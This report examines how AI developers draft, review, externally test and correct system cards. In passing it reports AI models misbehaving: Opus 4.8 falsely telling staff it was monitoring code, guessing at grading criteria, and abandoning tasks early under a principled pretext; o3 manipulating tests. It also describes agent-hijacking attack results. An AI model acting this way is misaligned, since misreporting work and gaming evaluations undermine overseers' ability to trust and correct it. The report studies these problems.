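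Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outside organizations supplied some of the text and scores. The UK AI Security Institute wrote up its conclusions, which the card reproduces as a separate passage. The model's name appears there in square brackets, probably because the drafters replaced a code name. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, graded the model's RNA sequence designs by the same standard it had applied to 57 people since 2018.

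Anthropic says the alignment investigation drew on "over a hundred hours of expert time", during which experts read "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts by hand. Software produced tens or hundreds of thousands more for targeted tests and screened a large share of the records from one stage of training. Reading a thousand transcripts in a hundred hours would leave six minutes for each and no time for anything else. The work was only possible because AI did most of the reading. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers looked at the summaries and some of the originals.

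The figure of a hundred hours is a minimum and covers the investigation, so it may not include writing. It equals two and a half working weeks for one person, which is modest for the longest section of the card, but the true total could be much higher. Anthropic gives no equivalent figure for the other sections.

### Taking material from an earlier card

Anthropic could save a lot of work on the Opus 4.8 card because it had already documented a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview fell below a danger threshold and Opus 4.8 is weaker in the relevant ways, Opus 4.8 should fall below it too.

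Anthropic used this reasoning several times. For biological weapons, it ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, skipping sessions with expert testers and "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people with a task. For chemical weapons, it did no dedicated expert testing and relied on what chemists had found with Mythos Preview. It also ran no new staff survey on whether the model could automate AI research, stating that the earlier conclusions "carry over directly".

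The argument is sound as long as the new model is weaker in every area that matters. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests, so the drafters had to explain why this did not undermine the conclusion.

In one test, the models had to design DNA fragments that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten disease-causing agents and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes that its grading script wrongly marked down a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and says it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

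In the other test, the models predicted how well RNA sequences would work. Opus 4.8 ranked the full set slightly better than Mythos Preview, scoring 0.786 against 0.768, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Anthropic also reported a second measure covering only the sequences each model had placed in its top 5%, because, it said, a real project would build only the most promising ones. On that measure, Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

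This is a sensible reason, but a measure that authors add to explain an awkward result deserves more suspicion than one they chose beforehand. The new measure also has no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported both measures, so readers can at least see how the change affected the result.

In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI applied the safety results for GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5-thinking-pro, which is the same model with more computation running in parallel for each answer. OpenAI decided that the results were "strong proxies" and did not rerun the tests. More computation can change what a model is able to do, so a small check in the more powerful setting would make this assumption easier to accept.

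Google reuses far more from earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is nine pages long, including the cover. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for ten of its headings, including architecture, training data, known limitations, acceptable use, safety policies, and risks and mitigations. The new material is mainly a description, a list of where the model is available, benchmark results, and two safety tables. In practice, the document works like an addendum, although its title is "Model Card".

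The first safety table gives only changes from the previous model, such as a change of 0.33 percentage points in an automated test of answers to images, so a reader cannot tell how often the model fails. Google DeepMind adds that its staff checked the losses by hand and found that most were false alarms or not serious. The second table summarises severe risks in a few sentences for each area, with more detail in a separate report. It is based on a new, full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks, Google tested the model both with and without its Deep Think mode, which uses more computation, and found no sign that the mode made the model more capable.

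A fixed short form like Google's gives staff less text to check and lets them describe the training data once for a whole series of models. However, old text can remain in the form where it no longer fits. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, the column heading of the first safety table gives Gemini 3.0 Pro as the comparison model, but a footnote to the table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another footnote mentions earlier versions of the card for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both footnotes look left over from earlier cards, and the first leaves some doubt about which model the figures compare against.

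Anthropic's approach has a different drawback. The Opus 4.8 card is long, but anyone who wants the full argument about automated AI research also needs the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. A good rule for either kind of card would be to repeat the conclusion and the main reason for it, and refer to the older document only for the details.

### Deciding what to publish

Some tests stop being useful because every recent model does well on them. Anthropic dropped a group of AI research tasks from the Opus 4.8 card after recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them. OpenAI kept its standard test for forbidden content in the card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user, but warned that the test no longer gave a useful signal. Keeping an old test makes it possible to follow a trend from card to card and notice if a model gets worse. A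 company that drops one should explain why, as Anthropic did, or readers may suspect that the latest result was bad.

The amount of detail also depends on the basis for a conclusion. Under its policy, Anthropic may write less about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if it has already put in place the protections it considers necessary above that threshold. The model's exact level of ability then matters less, and readers need more evidence that the protections work.

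When it asked Claude Mythos Preview to check a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, Anthropic gave its reasons for withholding material. It mentioned competitively sensitive information, details that could draw attention to ways of misusing a model, and claims the authors could not yet make with confidence. Otherwise, the authors wanted to be as transparent as they could.

Commercial secrecy is easiest to see in the account of the training data. Anthropic calls the data a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models, but gives no sizes or proportions. Elsewhere, the drafters could remove a secret without losing the point. The card includes real exchanges in which Opus 4.8 let down Anthropic's own staff, for example by saying that it was watching a set of code changes when nothing was running. In these exchanges, labels in square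 brackets replace the names of internal programs.

Publishing a test in full can also ruin it. Dyno's RNA sequences are unpublished, so no model can have learned the answers in training. If Anthropic printed the sequences, later models might learn the answers. The card describes the task, the scoring and the time allowed, which is enough to understand the result but not to repeat the test.

Withholding weak claims is the hardest of these choices for outsiders to judge. A company should not publish every rumour from its testing, but early signs of a problem are often weak, and a strict standard of proof would keep them out of the card. Anthropic did include some uncertain findings in this case. It reported that in about one training episode in a thousand, the model tried to guess what would earn a good grade, even where this departed from the task's purpose. It called this a concerning trend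 but said it had not led to more bad behaviour in practice.

### Drafting with software

Most models come from people with no editor or launch team. One way to help them is to show them a model card's headings while they work. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool called DocML to do this. They had found that fewer than 10% of 132 documents for published models described how the developer had dealt with ethical problems.

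DocML is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write "notebooks" that mix code, results and text. It opens a panel beside the notebook that lists the sections of the model card proposal. Clicking a section creates a text cell in the notebook, so the card and the code stay in one file. Pointing at a heading shows a short description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. When the author exports the card, DocML warns of any empty sections.

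The tool also links sections of the card to code. It recognises common commands for tasks such as cleaning data or training a model, and labels the cells that contain them. Authors can correct the labels. Someone updating the section on training can then jump straight to the code it describes.

Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people with notebook experience, half of whom used the tool. All of them first heard about the model card proposal. Each person received a notebook and an incomplete model card that was inconsistent with it in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the documentation, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

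Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of data on race, and none of the eight without it did. Six of the eight with DocML kept the notebook and the card consistent during the first task, compared with two of the eight without it. People without DocML also spent more time scrolling to find the right code.

DocML did not help people find existing mistakes. Each group of eight people had 24 planted errors to find in total. The group with the tool fixed nine, and the group without it fixed ten. A wrong number in a completed section is harder to notice than an empty heading because someone has to compare it with the code.

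The result on ethics is also weaker than it sounds. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the DocML half one time in ten. The session lasted about an hour and everyone had just been reminded of model cards, so it cannot show whether people would keep responding to the prompts after months of use.

### Drafts written by language models

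Developers can now use language models to draft the text as well as to request it. OpenAI expects its editor to use AI to speed up drafting, summarise source material, find precedents in earlier documents and prepare packets for reviewers. There is little evidence on how well AI drafts frontier system cards, but two groups tested AI drafting in 2026 on the shorter cards of publicly shared models.

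Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, took 48 cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They picked long English cards for popular models, with no more than one from each organisation. They then tried rearranging each card to fit a standard template and writing a new card from the model's other files.

To rearrange each old card, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking the card and the template and told it to add nothing. They checked the results by hand against a list of the separate facts in each original, typically 69. The median card kept 93.8% of its facts, and the worst kept 47.9%. Only 1.9% of the subsections contained text that belonged elsewhere, but 10.2% contained something that the original did not support. Unsupported additions were most common under intended users and ethical considerations. For example, if a card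 named one or two kinds of user, the model might expand the list to researchers, developers, businesses and educators.

Writing a new card is harder. Toma and colleagues removed the existing card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files and any research paper about the model. Gemini had to cite a source for every piece of information and write "Insufficient information" where it found none. Two AI models then checked each section against the cited files, and a third settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 had one to three faulty sections each.

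About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and the source it cited, often a wrong dataset size or training setting. About 23% were plausible guesses, such as inferring a model's speciality from its name. The remaining 17% were references the checkers could not confirm, partly because some files were too large or of the wrong type to show to them. The sources sometimes conflicted. For the speech model Whisper, the research paper gives 80 audio channels and the model's settings file gives 128, and the generated card repeated the older number, 80.

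The 54% may overstate the quality of the generated cards. One of the two main checkers was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards, and no person confirmed the verdicts. The checkers also looked for false statements but not omissions, so a card could avoid errors by leaving out the information people most need. Seventeen of the generated cards had nothing on the training datasets and 12 had no caveats, compared with three of the originals in each case.

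*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions on a larger scale. Its benchmark covers 2,541 models and datasets, each with a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. To make a reference card for each, one AI model picked out relevant passages from all three sources, three others wrote drafts, and a larger model checked the drafts against the sources and merged them into one card. Zhang, Li and colleagues used two different models for this editing step and averaged the results. Two human experts examined a sample of 100 and preferred the edited cards to an unedited draft. One of them rated the two edited versions 4.48 and 4.36 out of 5, and the unedited draft 3.71.

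Ten models then had to write the cards from the research papers alone. Three AI judges rated the quality of what they wrote, and a completeness score measured how much they covered:

completeness = fields filled in both cards ÷ fields filled in the reference card

If the reference card has 14 filled fields and the new card fills 11 of them, the score is 11 ÷ 14, or 0.786. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, averaged the same score, leaving out about 21% of the fields in model cards.

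| Model | Quality of model cards (out of 5) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 0.216 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.00 | 0.181 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.94 | 0.734 |

The judges rated GPT-5-Mini's text second best, but the model left almost four fifths of the fields empty, so anyone reading only the completed fields would think it had done well. Across all ten models, completeness was above 0.7 for explicit facts such as model details and performance, and below 0.5 for ethical considerations and maintenance. Zhang and colleagues also gave the best model the code repository and the Hugging Face page, but this made almost no difference. They conclude that the facts were available, but the model failed to find them scattered through long documents.

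Qwen may lead partly because the benchmark favours it. The same model picked out the passages for the reference cards, and one of the three judges was a larger Qwen model. All the models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026, which would probably leave out less and copy numbers more accurately.

Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as "structured preliminary drafts subject to human oversight". Software can do part of this checking by comparing every number in a draft with a table of results. But if nobody wrote down why the developer chose a dataset or which uses it meant to rule out, a language model cannot look up the answer, so someone has to ask the people who made the model.

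## Reviewing a draft before publication

A draft system card can go through several kinds of review. Technical colleagues check it against the results, lawyers and communications staff look for legal and public relations problems, and a senior official decides how the results affect the company's view of the risk. Outside testers may add their own findings. Anthropic has also had one of its AI models compare a draft with staff's private messages to one another. These reviewers have very different amounts of power over the final text.

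### Review inside the company

At Anthropic, colleagues comment on the specialists' findings before the findings go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic does not say who gives this feedback, how long they have, or whether the authors must respond to it.

Colleagues who know the tests can spot numbers that are correct but misleading and ask for a footnote explaining them. Few people outside the testing team would know to do this. One table in the card shows how often an attacker with 200 attempts managed to hijack Opus 4.8 while it operated a computer and reasoned before acting. The attacker succeeded in 50.0% of test cases without the added safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards seem to make things worse. But according to a footnote, there were only 14 test cases, and the whole difference came from one case in which a single attempt out of 200 got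 through.

Colleagues are less likely to question an assumption the whole team shares, or to notice that nobody ran an important test. Many of them have also worked on the model and want the launch to go ahead.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has more power because the officer's decision settles the card's main conclusion about catastrophic risk. But the officer relies on what the specialists submit, and Anthropic does not mention any similar approval for the rest of the card.

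Other companies have also explained who makes decisions about a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a company governance body to approve the safety case before general release if a model has reached one of the framework's danger thresholds. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. People who can hold back a model can in effect hold back its card too, but they may approve the model without reading the card closely.

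Companies say little in public about how lawyers and communications staff change a draft. Lawyers can check that a document contains everything the law requires and leaves out trade secrets. They also have reason to question poorly supported statements about catastrophic risk, because California can fine a large developer for a materially false one. They usually can't tell whether an experiment was sound. Communications staff can point out a sentence that reporters will misread, but they may also want to tone down one that is true and embarrassing. Outsiders never see the earlier drafts, so they can't tell which kind of change the staff made.

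### Claude Mythos Preview's review of the Opus 4.8 draft

Anthropic tried another kind of check on the alignment assessment, the longest section of the Opus 4.8 card. It gave Claude Mythos Preview the near-final text and access to many internal Slack channels, which contained the "vast majority" of the discussion about the assessment. The model could also delegate part of the work to other AI agents.

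Staff asked Mythos Preview whether the draft summarized their investigations broadly accurately, and whether it misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns. They told it to focus on the larger points rather than typos. They also asked for a short opinion they could publish, under the same limits on confidential, hazardous and poorly supported material as the card.

Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid". It found no false statements and no evidence of omissions in bad faith. The draft, it noted, gave a prominent place to the trend that had worried staff most, which was the model's guessing about how its work would be graded. It also found three weaknesses:

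- The draft concluded that this guessing had not affected the model's outward behaviour. But no test had looked specifically for training-gaming, in which a model behaves in whatever way it expects training to reward.
- Staff had often discussed the model's habit of stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle. Some evidence from its internal workings suggested that it was aware of taking a shortcut. The draft did not clearly connect this evidence with the complaints from early users.
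- One claim concerned transcripts from late in training. Mythos Preview recommended that the authors confirm they had checked the released snapshot too, in all the relevant kinds of task.

Anthropic printed the review in the card and described it as "broadly reasonable". It agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming, but did not say whether it had acted on the other two points. In the card's list of key findings, two pages before the review, Anthropic still says that the guessing did not lead to more unwanted behaviour in practice. The list omits the caveat that no test had checked for training-gaming.

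The instructions also told Mythos Preview to avoid earlier reviews and listed places where it might come across them. Anthropic found that without this warning, the model discovered its own review for the Opus 4.7 card and wrote a very similar one. Readers could not have known that the second review was largely a copy. Since the Opus 4.7 card had already been reviewed this way, Opus 4.8 was at least the second model whose card went through the process.

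A review like this can show whether a draft agrees with what staff wrote to one another. This is useful because outsiders cannot make the comparison, and a person would need a long time to read so many messages. The review cannot show whether the staff were right, and it will miss concerns raised only in meetings or in channels the model could not access.

The larger difficulty is that Anthropic trained the reviewer, Mythos Preview, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided whether to publish its opinion. Two models from the same company may also share blind spots. Mythos Preview could not change the text or delay publication, and it reviewed only one of the card's eight main sections. Anthropic's description of the exercise as "an experimental source of additional assurance" seems fair.

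Anthropic could learn more by testing the reviewing model. It could remove a known concern from a draft and see whether the model flagged the omission, or repeat the review with another developer's model. Running an open-weight model on its own computers would avoid sending private messages to a competitor.

### Outside testing before a release

With enough access and time, an outside tester can find what the company missed or did not want to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work by outsiders. Some run their own evaluations, some review the company's methods, and subject experts try the model on realistic tasks and fill in surveys.

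Outside organisations tested early snapshots of GPT-5 and saw selected results from OpenAI's own evaluations. Those working on cybersecurity and biology had versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer, which may reveal that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of o3 received both early snapshots and the final candidates for launch.

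Testers often have little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR was concerned about its short access to o3 and o4-mini. METR expected that more effort would have brought out better performance, but it still caught o3 manipulating tests in its own favour. A hurried test can therefore reveal worrying behaviour, but it is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

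The clearest example of reviewers changing a company's work before publication is the review of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight release. To estimate the worst that a criminal could do with the model, OpenAI trained it further to be dangerous. Few outside organisations could have repeated this training, so external reviewers instead spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results. Their advice led OpenAI to change the final training procedure. In its research paper and the system card, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected others. More companies should publish this information so that readers can see what the reviewers asked for.

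OpenAI's testers signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Contract excerpts it released in November 2025 require written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so a tester could not freely explain the restrictions to readers. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

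Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have had more influence over the text. METR (2025), which reviewed a pilot report on sabotage by AI models, says the process led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR also examined Anthropic's redactions and found them justified on balance.

To review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that are missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR published its review on 8 May and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly (METR, 2026). The review came too late to affect the first published version, but METR could examine the argument at length without delaying a launch.

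Access to both versions also lets a reviewer catch public wording that is true but not very informative. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unredacted version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

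### Evaluators working inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work on their premises. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

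OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than the others' work is. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain the terms of their agreements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further details of the agreements with Apollo and METR.

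| Evaluator | Time and staff | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, snapshots, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; claims from staff conversations need confirmation |
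| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on one training run | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's earlier project at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. Its only payment was free use of Anthropic's models. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made heavy redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and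 could not discuss, but said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Byrne has a good point, because Anthropic has already shown the evidence to one outside organisation and could show it to another that agrees to keep it private.

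Reports can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it about a problem unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Staff may still speak less openly if they know the company will have to confirm what they said.

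Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend if Greenblatt is right that most of the risk comes from those models. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question management about them.

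OpenAI can also ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before evaluators make them public. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less for a finding that a test was badly designed. Any delay may also mean that a system card comes out without a result its readers needed. A fixed maximum delay, with exceptions only for dangerous details, would prevent most of the harm.

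NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed with OpenAI's programme, which they think falls far short of what the company had promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but also concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge.

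Full access would not make an evaluator independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and Accenture's staff already make up the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

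Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the terms do not remove the problem. An evaluator can embarrass a company by publishing a critical report or announcing that it has lost access, but it cannot make the company rewrite a card or postpone a release.

### What a report of an outside review should state

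Readers can judge an outside review only if they know how the reviewers worked. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard list of this information, which could be a separate document or a section of a system card. They drew the list from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with experts. They say reviewers should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings throughout. Reviewers should also report on six subjects.

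Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 2 points for full information on a subject, 1 for a little and 0 for none:

| Subject | What readers should learn | Average score | Reports with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 | 8 |
| Scope | What they tested, why, and when the results will be out of date | 1.25 | 0 |
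| Method | How the test worked and what the scores mean | 1.15 | 0 |
| Access and resources | Which version they saw, with or without safeguards, and their time, computing power and funding | 0.35 | 13 |
| Integrity | Who chose them and who paid | 0.15 | 17 |
| Review | Any independent check of the methods, and how to request corrections | 1.10 | 2 |

The 20 reports described the tests much better than the conditions under which people ran them. None gave full information on access or integrity. Many were developers' own papers and cards, for which who paid is a less pressing question. Seven were outside reports from Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Three of these gave a little information about access, but none covered how the company chose or paid the evaluators.

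The scores measure only what a report discloses. A report that stated and justified the lack of any independent check would earn full marks for review, while an excellent test with a short write-up would score badly. The sample also ends in February 2025, so it excludes the arrangements of late 2026. METR's November report discloses the staff time, the funding and the effect of the redactions. Transluce has promised to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

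Developers could put the same facts beside any outside result they quote. The Opus 4.8 card states that the UK AI Security Institute had an early snapshot, which is a start. A few more lines could cover how long the testers had, whether the safeguards were on, who paid, and what the company asked them to leave out.

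## Correcting and updating a published card

A developer may need to change a published card because the original text contains an error, the model or its safeguards have changed, or new evidence has come in about an unchanged model. It helps to distinguish these cases because the old text has a different value in each. An error was wrong when it was published, but text that predates a change to the model still describes the old version, which some people may be using. An old test result remains a correct report of that test, even if a better test has since replaced it.

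There are also several ways to make the change, and none of them suits all three tasks.

| Method | Correcting an error | Recording a change in the model | Adding later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | Acceptable for spelling; otherwise people go on relying on the wrong text | Removes the description of the old version | Makes it look as if the developer knew at release |
| Dated changelog | Usually best, if it gives the old and new wording | Enough for small changes | Works well if the old result stays visible |
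| Addendum | Easy to miss, since the error stays in the original | Good for a version with few differences | Good for a new group of tests |
| New card | Excessive | Best for a major change | Rarely necessary |
| Live page of results | Leaves the card's text wrong | Shows current scores, but older ones may disappear | Good for tests that staff repeat regularly |

### Errors in the original text

Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. In a changelog on the page after the cover, Anthropic reports removing a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also fixed two model names and clarified the name of an internal capability index that readers could have confused with a public leaderboard. Finally, it corrected its summary of a model welfare assessment by Eleos AI Research, an outside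 group, because the summary did not match the latest version of the group's report.

One day is a fast correction, but the entry doesn't reproduce the incorrect quotation, so anyone who had already repeated it would need the original PDF to identify it.

The correction to the Claude Opus 4.8 card is easier to use because the changelog prints both the old and new wording. Six days after publishing the card, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in a section on tests with several AI agents working together. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so a token limit restricts how much work the agents can do. Someone repeating the test with a million tokens might have got a lower score without knowing why.

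Small corrections can also affect a card's main conclusion. The executive summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, gave the risk from the model acting in unintended ways as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic changed this to "very low", the level in the full assessment. Until then, people who read only the summary had the wrong risk level. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" and treated the difference as a real change.

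In the same update, Anthropic corrected its account of a test called BenchCAD. The original account described a grading change that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the test. The scores did not change.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The changelog entry, dated 22 September, 19 days after publication, attributes the revision to a "misconfiguration" but gives neither the old scores nor the faulty setting. A reader who has only the current card can't tell whether the error had made the model look better or worse.

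A useful correction entry needs the date, the place in the document, the old and new text, and the reason for the change. It should also cover any conclusion elsewhere in the card that the correction affects. Two or three sentences are usually enough.

### Evidence that arrives later

The changelog for Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes close to this standard. The card appeared on 17 February 2026 with scores on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Models sometimes find the test's answers online instead of doing the research. Anthropic later built a better way to detect this and lowered two scores on 6 March.

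For a single agent, the new check found nine more questions that the model had answered in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the test, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. For a team of agents, the check found 11 such questions. Anthropic blocked the pages that leaked the answers and reran those questions. The agents still answered five correctly, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

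This is enough detail for an outsider to check the arithmetic. If nine questions account for 0.71 percentage points, the test has about 1,270 questions, and a fall of 0.55 points corresponds to seven questions. The changelog explains only six, since five of the 11 remained correct. The difference of one question hardly matters and may have a simple explanation, such as another small change in the scoring. But outsiders could not have noticed it if Anthropic had replaced the scores without comment.

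Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent result. The card has a separate section on how the score varies with the amount of computation, and some of those figures may still include answers that the model found by cheating. Checking every configuration costs money, so rechecking only one result is reasonable as long as the company discloses it.

OpenAI handled new versions of its alignment tests differently in the Astra card, keeping the original results in the main text with an added note and putting Astra's results on the updated tests in an appendix. Readers can therefore see both what OpenAI knew at release and what it learned afterwards.

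Six days after release, OpenAI had also expanded the same card's discussion of limitations, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It rewrote a section on models that reason about how people will grade or monitor them, and removed a chart "to reduce confusion". The additions improve the card, but deleting the chart is more questionable because a warning beside it would have reduced the confusion without removing evidence.

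Developers can also date the new passage itself. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, a discussion of automated attacks on the model begins with "Added August 3, 2026". A date in the text is a helpful addition to the changelog because people often reach a section through a search or a link and never see the changelog.

Later evidence about a model can also appear in another model's card, while the original card stays unchanged. OpenAI's May *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August updates to a newer family of models, gives scores for both again. Each score is the share of difficult conversations in which the model's answer did not break OpenAI's rules.

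| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant, May document | GPT-5.3 Instant, August document | GPT-5.5 Instant, May document | GPT-5.5 Instant, August document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.904 | 1.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.925 |

In May, GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than its predecessor on hate, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. In August, both models had perfect scores. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time, and that scores for older models come from their latest versions and "may vary slightly", but a rise from 0.827 to 1.000 is not slight. The August document has separate columns for GPT-5.5 Instant's May and June updates, so the first column presumably shows the original model, and a change in the test is a likelier explanation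 than a change in the model.

Both sets of scores may be correct, but a reader who compared GPT-5.5 Instant's score from the May card with a newer model's score from the August document would be comparing results from different tests. Comparing models only within one document is safer. Developers could make comparisons easier by numbering each version of a test, as they do with models.

### Changes to the model and its safeguards

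A card written at release describes the model as it was then, but the company may keep changing the product for months. If nobody updates the card, it goes out of date, even though every sentence was true when staff wrote it.

The problem is hard to notice because the model's name often stays the same. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, but its coding tool, Codex, and another product, ChatGPT Work, continued to use the July versions. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month in the August document, but a customer who knows only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" still has to find out which version their product uses to know which document to read.

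An update can make some results worse. The August version of Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, scored 0.901 in simulated conversations about self-harm, while the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.967. OpenAI reports that this difference was statistically significant, but that it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model with real users. Someone relying on an earlier card would not have known about either finding.

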